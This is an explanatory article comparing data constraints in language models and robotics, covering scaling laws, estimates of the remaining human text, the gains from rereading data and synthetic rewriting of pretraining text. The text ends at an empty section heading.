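# Does running out of human text end language's data advantage over physical domains?

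## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from web pages, books, news and computer code that people wrote for other reasons. This text already existed when companies began training the models, and they could collect most of it by copying files. Robots and other machines that act in the physical world had no such store of data. People have to make a robot's training examples, for instance by steering a mechanical arm to fold a towel while cameras and motor sensors record every movement. Some roboticists think this is a main reason chatbots have advanced so much faster than household robots.

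Language's data advantage over physical domains may be shrinking. Developers of language models have used up much of the good human text, and they increasingly have models generate training data by writing new text or practising tasks, which costs money for every example. Robotics companies have always paid for every example. Does running out of human text end language's advantage, or does the text already collected keep language ahead? Answering that requires defining "ahead" and some technical terms.

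### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the language and the model.

Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. People don't need to label the text, because the next token in the document is the correct answer. Later, smaller stages, called post-training, adapt the model to a particular job, such as answering questions, writing software or controlling one type of robot.

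Reinforcement learning is one method of post-training. The model attempts a task, a grader (which can be a program, another model or a person) scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. The model generates its own attempts, but someone still has to supply the tasks and the grader.

Synthetic data is training data that comes from a model or a simulator instead of from recordings of people or the world. The explainer *Synthetic Data* gives examples from every stage of training: models rewrite messy web pages for pretraining, write worked examples for weaker models to imitate, and invent tasks for reinforcement learning. The boundary between synthetic data and reinforcement learning is blurred because a rollout is also text that a model wrote, though reinforcement learning adds a score.

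### What more data buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power behind it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the best-known one from more than 400 language models, which ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its predictions:

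L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

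An exponent as small as 0.28 means steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the data removes only about 18 percent of the data penalty, and halving the penalty takes roughly twelve times as much data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts its data penalty at about 0.16. With 15 trillion tokens, the penalty would be 0.08. Halving it again would take nearly 180 trillion tokens, which is close to the entire usable stock of text, estimated by researchers at a few hundred trillion.

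Demand for text grows with computing power. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, which in practice has meant about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with computing power raised to (α − β)/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for how quickly loss falls as parameters and data increase. The ratio therefore stays almost constant when α and β are nearly equal, and a developer with ten times the computing power needs a little over three times the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out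 that the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss only for a given training budget, and that developers often train a small model on far more tokens because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

The formula is useful for showing the general shape of the curve, but it forecasts poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and its errors grew as the gap in computing power widened. The formula also assumes fresh text that the model sees about once. D is only a count of tokens, so a token copied for free counts the same as one an expert was paid to write.

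### Four meanings of "data advantage"

The data gap between language and robotics involves at least four quantities, though it is usually described as a single gap. Running out of text does not affect them all in the same way.

One consideration is the size of the inherited stock, meaning the usable data that existed before anyone set out to collect it for training. Text is less exceptional in size than people often assume. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), in figures since revised for 2024, put the text of the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens. In comparable units, the web's images came to 300 trillion and its video to 1,350 trillion, more than twice the text. Text stands out for its form, because a model that has to produce writing can learn directly from writing, whereas a film of someone scrubbing a pan does not record the motor commands a robot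 would need to do the same.

Another quantity is the cost of one more example. For text on the open web, this was close to zero. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) contrasts this passive collection with the active interaction that physical data requires, where wear, electricity and human supervision add to the cost of each sample and nobody can copy an hour of real time the way they copy a file. Running out of human text matters most for this quantity, because new examples are then no longer nearly free.

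How hard the data is to check also matters. Developers filter web text but do not verify it line by line. Generated examples need closer checking, because a model that trains on its own mistakes may learn them. A proof checker can settle mechanically whether a formal proof holds, and a test suite can show whether a program runs, but checking a folded towel takes a camera and some judgement. Language is not always easier to check, though. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Patel that anyone can see when a T-shirt is badly folded, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice.

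The last kind of advantage is how far old data makes new data cheaper to produce. A model trained on most of the public web can use what it learned from text collected years earlier to rewrite a document in another style, attempt a mathematics problem with some chance of success, or grade another model's answer. This advantage could remain after the stock of human text runs out, since training on a text does not destroy it. It is also the hardest to measure, because it has no listed price.

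### The 100,000-year data gap

The most widely repeated figure for the gap comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train current text and image models. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on a comparable amount of data would be 100,000 years away.

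*Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* takes 15 trillion tokens as a round figure for a leading model's training set. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours, which is about 86,000 years. Text alone therefore accounts for most of Goldberg's number. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumed 300 words a minute and arrived at 100 million hours, or 20,000 years. These figures imply a training set of little more than two trillion tokens and a reader who stops for about ten hours a day.

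Goldberg has described the 100,000-year figure in different ways. His article counts images as well as text, and so does *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the abstract of a talk at New York University. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he described it as the time needed to read all the text on the internet. That cannot be right if Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 510 trillion tokens is even roughly correct, because reading that many would take almost three million years. The figure fits a training set, not the whole web. In the abstract of a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Goldberg gave the gap as a ratio, "100,000x", which matches the number of years only because the largest robot dataset was one year long. Ambi's machines had by then logged some 200,000 hours,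 or about 22 years. Measured against those hours, the ratio is below 5,000, although the recordings cover a narrow range of tasks.

A more basic difficulty is that an hour of reading and an hour of robot operation are not comparable units of data. Human reading speed has no bearing on how a model trains. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens. An hour of robot video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 images, each worth hundreds of tokens, but most are nearly identical to the frame before. Levine told Patel that the raw bytes are enormous in number but carry comparatively little information. He preferred to compare his company's recordings with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and put that difference at a factor of ten to a hundred. Another measure reverses the gap. Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that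 a four-year-old child has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models.

The number is also a poor guide to how long collection would take, because the rate can change. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that one robot, recording one useful token per frame at ten frames a second, would need over 6,000 years of continuous work to gather two trillion useful tokens. The author raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle and wasted time. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years, or about eight months if simulation and human video each multiplied the data by ten. The author acknowledges that these last two multipliers are guesses. Still, the calculation shifts attention from the size of the gap to the price and usefulness of an hour of data, where Goldberg has a stronger argument than his headline figure. In an interview published by The Robot Report,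 he pointed out that when a person steers a robot by remote control to record training data, eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data.

### The two claims

The equal-footing claim holds that once every domain has to produce its data, all of them face similar costs. Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, has put forward a mild version. He had earlier written, in *Robotics Is Becoming AI's Ultimate Testing Ground*, that language models benefit from the internet's "digital exhaust" while robotics suffers from a scarcity of data. By September 2026, in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, he wrote that this distinction was starting to look "less clean". Robotics companies had begun to train on human video, in one case more than a million hours, while publishers and website owners were attaching conditions and prices to text. Lorica argues that useful data in both fields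 is now the product of a process. He does not say that the processes cost the same, and he stresses that human video is only raw material for robot data.

A much stronger version of the argument combines two other sources. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They expect experience, the data a system generates by interacting with its environment, eventually to dwarf the human data used today. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated 100 million more. If other fields follow that pattern, existing human data will end up as a tiny fraction of the data that matters. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) address cost. They observe that pretraining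 had the whole internet to draw on, whereas developers must build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, often with a great deal of labour. On this view, a company that commissions a simulated accounting office for a language model is doing much the same thing as one that builds a practice kitchen for a robot. However, neither source compares language with robotics. Both could be right about language even if the office costs a hundredth as much per useful lesson as the kitchen, so the claim needs figures for both domains.

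The head-start claim holds that the text already collected keeps language ahead even after new text runs out. *The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the strongest form of this claim, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows occasionally. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible twenty-token answers. A model that picked tokens at random would almost never produce a correct one, so the grader would have nothing to reward. Pretraining on human text concentrates the model's guesses where good answers are likely. Jiang calls this an "exploration tax" that developers have paid in advance. If that is correct, old text makes every later rollout more likely to produce an answer worth rewarding. Levine adds that text should be especially good for this purpose because it has "already been abstracted into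 those bits that we as humans care about", whereas a camera records clouds as faithfully as pedestrians.

AlphaProof fits both claims. The generated proofs outnumber the human ones by a thousand to one, but the human ones came first, and the dispute is over how much the system depended on them. A head start from human data is not always necessary, since an earlier program, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. But a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton concede that systems of that generation never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

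The claims are also partly compatible. A new example could cost the same in both domains and still teach a language model more, because that model has already learned from more data. Existing text can also help outside language. Physical Intelligence, for example, built its robot controller on Gemma, an openly available Google model that had already learned from text. To the extent that this approach works, it also lets robot models learn more from the same robot data, so language's lead over robotics could narrow even though its head start is real.

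## How much human text is left and what rereading it yields

Language's data advantage depends partly on how much usable human text exists and partly on how much a model still gains from text that earlier models were trained on. Researchers have measured that gain more carefully than the amount of text.

### Where the figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from

In the best-known estimate, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started with the number of web pages in Google's index, which they used as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. Their central estimate was 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page from Common Crawl,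 a public archive of web pages, and counted one token for every four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives nearly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which let every input vary over its range, had a median of 510 trillion.

Much of that text, such as duplicates, spam and product lists, is poor training material. From two filtering experiments, one of which got its best results using only a tenth of the raw text, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text once they had removed duplicates. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied this by three to five, because a model can learn more by reading the same text more than once. The experiments they relied on allowed a factor of up to 15, but they thought the top of that range would need a wasteful number of passes.

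The figure of 300 trillion tokens therefore overstates the amount of distinct text, since about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each read three times, would produce it. Adding the gains from rereading to that figure would count them twice.

To estimate when developers would reach this limit, Villalobos and colleagues combined two forecasts of demand for text. One extended the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from expected computing power and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The stock of text grows by perhaps 0 to 10 percent a year, much more slowly than demand. The median date was 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. For developers who train small models on extra text, they estimated earlier dates: 2027 at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and 2025 at a hundred times.

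The 2022 version of the same paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training data was an even mix of web text and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform the curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Nearly all of this increase came from researchers finding better uses for existing text, rather than from people writing more.

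### Training sets in 2026

In 2024, the largest training sets typically held around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, gives 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek trained each of its two V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. Most models use less. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small models that a single researcher trained on 1.02 trillion tokens each. The median among competing models with published figures was about twelve times that, or about 12 trillion.

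From Llama 3 to DeepSeek's V4, the largest of these training sets a little more than doubled in two years. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it nearly six times as large. At the slower pace, training sets would not reach 300 trillion tokens until around the end of 2031, just inside the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it covers only developers who publish figures. Villalobos and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for lack of published figures. The totals also count tokens processed, so they may include repeats and text that other models wrote.

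The estimate of the stock includes text whose owners charge for it or refuse to let developers use it. DeepSeek says its pretraining data comes from public information on the internet and data licensed from third parties. The Decoder points out that the company names neither the datasets nor the licences, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 33 trillion tokens it paid for.

Even if owners withdrew half of all usable text, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only about ten months earlier, or about 21 months earlier at the slower growth of the past two years. These estimates count tokens, so they would understate the loss if the withdrawn half were of higher quality. Restrictions also hurt a newcomer more than a company that copied the pages years ago, provided that the law and its licences let the company keep using the copies.

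New web pages may be less useful for training than old ones, because more of them are machine-generated. DeepSeek reports filtering out "batched auto-generated and templated content".

Private text could enlarge the stock considerably. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), which could bring the raw total to three quadrillion. They expected this to delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and they doubted that developers would be able to use it. Training on private messages would gravely violate the writers' privacy, much of the text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and it is split among competing companies.

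### What "running out" means

In these projections, "running out" means that a single training run would use all the usable text. A developer who reaches that limit can no longer improve models by adding more text, but can still train every later model on the whole collection.

Developers could also keep improving models for a while by making them bigger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate that this could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

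What does end is the nearly free supply of new text, and replacing it by hand would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues imagined hiring ten million people to write 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. In a year they would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That works out at somewhere between a third of a cent and a cent or so per word, and it assumes a pace that no writer could keep up. Reading the old text again costs only computing time. (Having a model rewrite it is another option, with costs of its own.)

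### What a second reading is worth

Developers trained most early large language models on their text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of repeating the text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or full passes over the data. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size on 178 billion unique tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

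Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much as all the passes together. R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value, and its best-fit value was about 15. At that value, four passes teach the model as much as 3.7 times the original amount of fresh text, and sixteen passes as much as about 10.5 times. More passes can't raise this above 16 times.

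Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly. For each model size, they trained a series of models on fresh text only, then used them to work out how much fresh text it would have taken to match each model trained on repeats. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The value then fell, most quickly when the model had seen few tokens per parameter. They estimate that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the total number of tokens the model reads, including repeats, and N is its number of parameters. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

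The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that reading one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than repeatedly going through the whole collection.

### When another pass does harm

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their formula, which allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model trained on a small collection enough times begins to memorise particular sentences at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. This overfitting raises the model's loss on text held back for testing. About a quarter of the multi-pass runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would have given.

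Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and added a term for this damage to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms come from Chinchilla and represent unavoidable loss, limited model size and limited data. In the third, U × (1 + R) is the total number of tokens the model reads, so repeated tokens count the same as new ones. The fourth term adds a penalty for overfitting. It grows with the number of extra passes R, and because δ is greater than 1, each pass adds more loss than the one before. The penalty also depends on N/U^γ, which compares model size with the amount of unique text, because large models overfit small collections faster. γ sets how much additional unique text reduces the penalty, κ sets how strongly the ratio affects it,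 and P sets its overall scale.

For their standard training settings, the fitted values were E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42, β = 0.4274, P = 3.271 × 10^−7, δ = 1.675, γ = 0.6355 and κ = 1.345. They differ from the Chinchilla constants because the models, text and tokens were different.

Take a model with 250 million parameters and a collection of 200 million tokens. The unavoidable loss and the size penalty together come to 2.49 however often the model reads the text. The other two terms pull in opposite directions:

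| Passes over the text | Penalty for limited data | Penalty for overfitting | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

Eight passes give the lowest loss, 3.21, and sixteen are worse than four. The same model would need about 980 million fresh tokens to reach that loss in a single pass, so rereading has the same effect as having almost five times as much text. A bigger model doesn't help here. With a billion parameters, the formula gives a lowest loss of 3.26, at three passes.

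Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether the formula helps in choosing a model's size and number of training passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, it predicts that a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes will do best. Muennighoff and colleagues' law instead predicts 950 million parameters and seven passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger was clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better. They traced the older prediction to a baseline formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had borrowed from other experiments and that fitted their own runs poorly.

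Researchers disagree about whether larger models should reread more or less. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found cases where it falls. Sixteen passes over a mathematical collection beat eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but eight beat sixteen in all twelve comparisons at 520 million. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the fact that Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, while Wang and Kanamori kept the scarce text the same. In Chai and Xiong's own runs on a fixed billion tokens, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

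Once developers have used all the text there is, their models will keep growing but the text won't, so each new generation should be able to reread it fewer times. It is hard to say how soon this would hold models back. In Chai and Xiong's fits, extra computing power stopped improving models trained on a fixed collection at around five or six passes and roughly one parameter for every three unique tokens. With 100 trillion unique tokens, a model would reach that limit at some 30 trillion parameters, nearly twenty times as many as DeepSeek's larger V4 model has. But the fits come from models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and DeepSeek's model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, so the calculation shows little except that the limit may still be some way off.

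### Getting more out of the same text

The number of useful passes also depends on how developers train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become if text was scarce but computing power was unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and found that, with standard settings, the loss eventually rose whether they added passes or parameters.

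The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Patterns that recur across many documents survive because the data keep reinforcing them, while memorised details tend to fade. The largest models did best with more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the loss fell along a smooth curve towards 3.43. The best standard model had reached 3.75.

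The second remedy was ensembling, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. This helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns. Combining many large models would lower the loss to an estimated 3.17. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to match strong weight decay alone, and 5.17 times as much to match weight decay and ensembling together. Both figures are for the limit of infinitely many parameters or models. To match the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text.

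Running several models for every answer would take a lot of compute, but it may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

Lovelace and colleagues' formula helps explain why weight decay works. When the researchers made weight decay ten times stronger than usual, the overfitting coefficient in the simplest version of their formula fell by about 70 percent. In the worked example, their constants for strong weight decay reduce the overfitting penalty at eight passes from 0.14 to 0.04 and raise the best number of passes from eight to about thirteen. Strong weight decay helps when text is scarce relative to computing power, but models that read their text only once did slightly worse with it.

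In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random input tokens during part of training, which makes memorising harder. They estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. *q0* (2026) describes training a varied population of models over hundreds of passes and combining them. On a small fixed collection, this method matched a baseline that had 12.9 times as much data.

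The most impressive figure, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency reported by Kim and colleagues, came partly from better tuning. They took an existing model and trained it further on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent across three mathematics tests, while a single model that used the full 73 billion averaged 39.2 percent. However, the single model used another team's settings. The ensemble beat a model trained with those settings on 4 billion tokens by ten points, and a smaller batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments) accounted for nearly four of them. Better tuning might have improved the model trained on the larger dataset too.

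All of these gains come from collections of at most a few billion tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment at four sizes up to 1.6 billion tokens and saw no sign of the advantage shrinking, but a leading developer's collection is about 20,000 times larger. The methods also need much more computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss from 100 million tokens by using about 7,000 times the computing power of a single efficient pass. That is feasible for a small collection but not for 30 trillion tokens. At full scale, developers can probably expect a gain closer to the modest factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues built into their estimate.

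### Scarce data outside language

Every experiment described above used text or code, so they don't show whether these methods would help robotics more than language. Robotics might have more to gain because the methods work best on small collections, which is what it has. The closest analogy to robot data in these experiments is a scarce type of text, such as a language with few speakers.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 2,000 training runs in which they mixed a small collection of text, for example 50 million tokens of German, into a practically unlimited supply of English. The models could usefully train on the German 15 to 20 times, whereas the usual advice is about four passes for a collection used alone. The fresh English kept the models from memorising the German. If robot recordings behave in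 the same way, a robotics company would get the most out of them by mixing them with something plentiful, such as web text or ordinary video.

It is unclear how well the analogy holds, because researchers disagree about which kinds of data tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that mathematics could be repeated for about five passes, and medical text, encyclopedia articles and code for fewer. They also found that more predictable types of text allowed more repetition, whereas Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources deteriorated faster. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues mixed each source with fresh web text, while Chai and Xiong trained on each one alone, but the results don't support a safe prediction for camera images and motor readings. Li and colleagues' mathematical model does suggest that noisy data should allow fewer passes, which would be a disadvantage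 for recordings from cheap sensors.

Rereading also adds no variety. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the best 1 percent of a web collection, repeated many times, with training on the best 10 percent, repeated fewer times. After 30 billion tokens, the broader selection gave a much lower loss, 2.33 against 2.80, so more varied text helped more than repeating better text. Similarly, repeating recordings from one kitchen doesn't show a robot any other kitchens.

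Even on generous assumptions, rereading barely narrows the gap between robot data and text. If repetition made every recording as useful as twenty, Goldberg's one year of robot data would be equivalent to 20 years, compared with 100,000 years of reading. Language models can reread too, and if both gain by the same factor, the ratio stays the same.

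## Making new training text out of old text

Rereading loses its value partly because a model begins to memorise the exact wording. One remedy is to have a language model restate each document in a different form, so that later models meet the same content in new sentences. These restatements, called rewrites, are now a standard ingredient of pretraining data. For one collection alone, Nemotron-CC, researchers rephrased two trillion tokens, as Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

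### How a rewriting pipeline works

The process starts with a source document, usually a web page that has passed a quality filter. Niklaus and colleagues used pages that a classifier had scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. Developers then instruct a rewriting model to turn the page into another form, such as a step-by-step tutorial, a list of questions and answers, a table, or a mathematics problem with a worked solution. They mix the rewrites with ordinary web text and train a new model on the mixture.

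To find out which of these choices matter, Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens of rewrites, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each variant, and averaged its scores on twelve tests. The rewriting instruction made the biggest difference. The best collection of unaltered web text, DCLM, scored 13.8. Mixtures containing mathematics problems scored 15.3 and those containing tables 14.8, but text produced by an older instruction to extract the knowledge from each page scored only 11.8, no better than the original pages.

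The size of the rewriting model mattered surprisingly little. Rewrites from a model with a billion parameters gave slightly better results than those from one with 27 billion. Variety in the rewrites mattered more than how closely the model followed instructions. Qwen 3, a Chinese model, followed the instruction for mathematics problems every time in a sample of 1,000, but more than three quarters of its outputs in a larger sample began in exactly the same way. SmolLM2, a small open model, finished its worked solutions only 68 percent of the time, yet models trained on its rewrites performed better.

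Mixing in natural text improved results for every rewriting instruction. For example, a model trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the training text was ordinary web pages. Models trained only on rewrites did worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the rewrites lack the variety of ordinary writing.

Rewriting also lets developers use pages they would otherwise throw away. Training on a mixture of good pages and rewritten poor ones gave a score of 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone and 8.8 for poor pages alone. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers would discard 60 to 90 percent of web text, so rewriting could enlarge the usable stock.

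Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, their final dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $44,000. Paying people to write as many words would cost more than a billion dollars at the wages Villalobos and colleagues assumed. But a rewrite gives a model much less new information than a fresh human document would, so comparing prices per token overstates the saving.

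### How much of the training text to rewrite

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the trade-offs in rewriting text. It examines how much computing power a developer should spend on rewriting, and whether a model trained on rewrites can become better than the model that wrote them.

Their formula predicts a model's loss as the sum of four parts. Two are the Chinchilla penalties for limited model size and limited data. The third, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, is a penalty for repeating natural text too often. The fourth is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. In Chinchilla this floor is a constant, but here it depends on the share of rewrites in the training text. Adding rewrites lowers the floor for the kinds of text that rewrites cover well, while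 removing natural text raises it for everything else, so the best share depends on what the model will be tested on. The formula assumes that rewrites change only the floor, and that a model approaches it at the same rate whatever the mixture.

Rewrites also use computing power that could have gone into training. Roberts and colleagues count the total number of arithmetic operations as:

C = 6ND + 4N_rRD

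The first term is the compute normally used for training. In the second, N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter needs two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six needed for training, because it does not adjust its parameters. But for every token it contributes, it processes two, one from the source and one that it writes.

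If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and 32 percent of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 operations to every six used for training, or about 21 percent. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters and a model of 22 billion, the same share of rewrites adds less than 2 percent. These estimates leave out the computation needed to train the rewriter. They also assume that each rewrite is as long as its source and that the chips generate text as efficiently as they read it.

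### Rewriting when natural text is plentiful

In their first experiment, Roberts and colleagues had more natural text than they could use and took their rewrites from FinePhrase. They fitted the formula to about 600 small training runs. The best share of rewrites was under 10 percent at the smallest computing budget and rose to a predicted 32 percent at one about 3,000 times larger. It rose because the compute needed to run a fixed rewriter becomes small relative to the growing amount needed for training.

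They then tested the prediction by training four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. They measured loss in bits per byte, another measure of prediction error for which lower is better, averaged over 16 sources of text. The loss was 1.061 with no rewrites, 0.983 with 32 percent rewrites, 0.988 with 50 percent and 1.052 with rewrites alone. The run at 32 percent came within 1.1 percent of its predicted loss, although it used 33 times as much computing power as the largest run used to make the prediction. The results at 32 and 50 percent are so close that it would matter little which a developer chose.

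The model trained on 32 percent rewrites beat SmolLM2, which wrote the rewrites, on 10 of the 16 sources, using about a tenth of the computing power used to train SmolLM2. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit the model trained on its rewrites, but the result is modest. SmolLM2 was still slightly ahead on average, at 0.972. The new model also had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and the version trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six sources.

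Some of the improvement probably came from other human text in SmolLM2's training data. Its 11 trillion training tokens included collections of code and mathematics, which were scarce in the web pages that Roberts and colleagues used. A third of the average gain came from one source, a collection of programming languages. The best share of rewrites eventually reached 100 percent for mathematics and code but stayed at zero for Wikipedia articles.

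The gain also depends on how good the natural text is. When Roberts and colleagues replaced their web pages with DCLM, which already gave lower losses, the best share of rewritten text fell to about 8 percent, even without counting the resources used for rewriting. The benefit shrank to about a fourteenth of its previous size. A leading developer with carefully filtered text may therefore gain much less than the 22-billion-parameter experiment suggests.

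### Rewriting when natural text runs short

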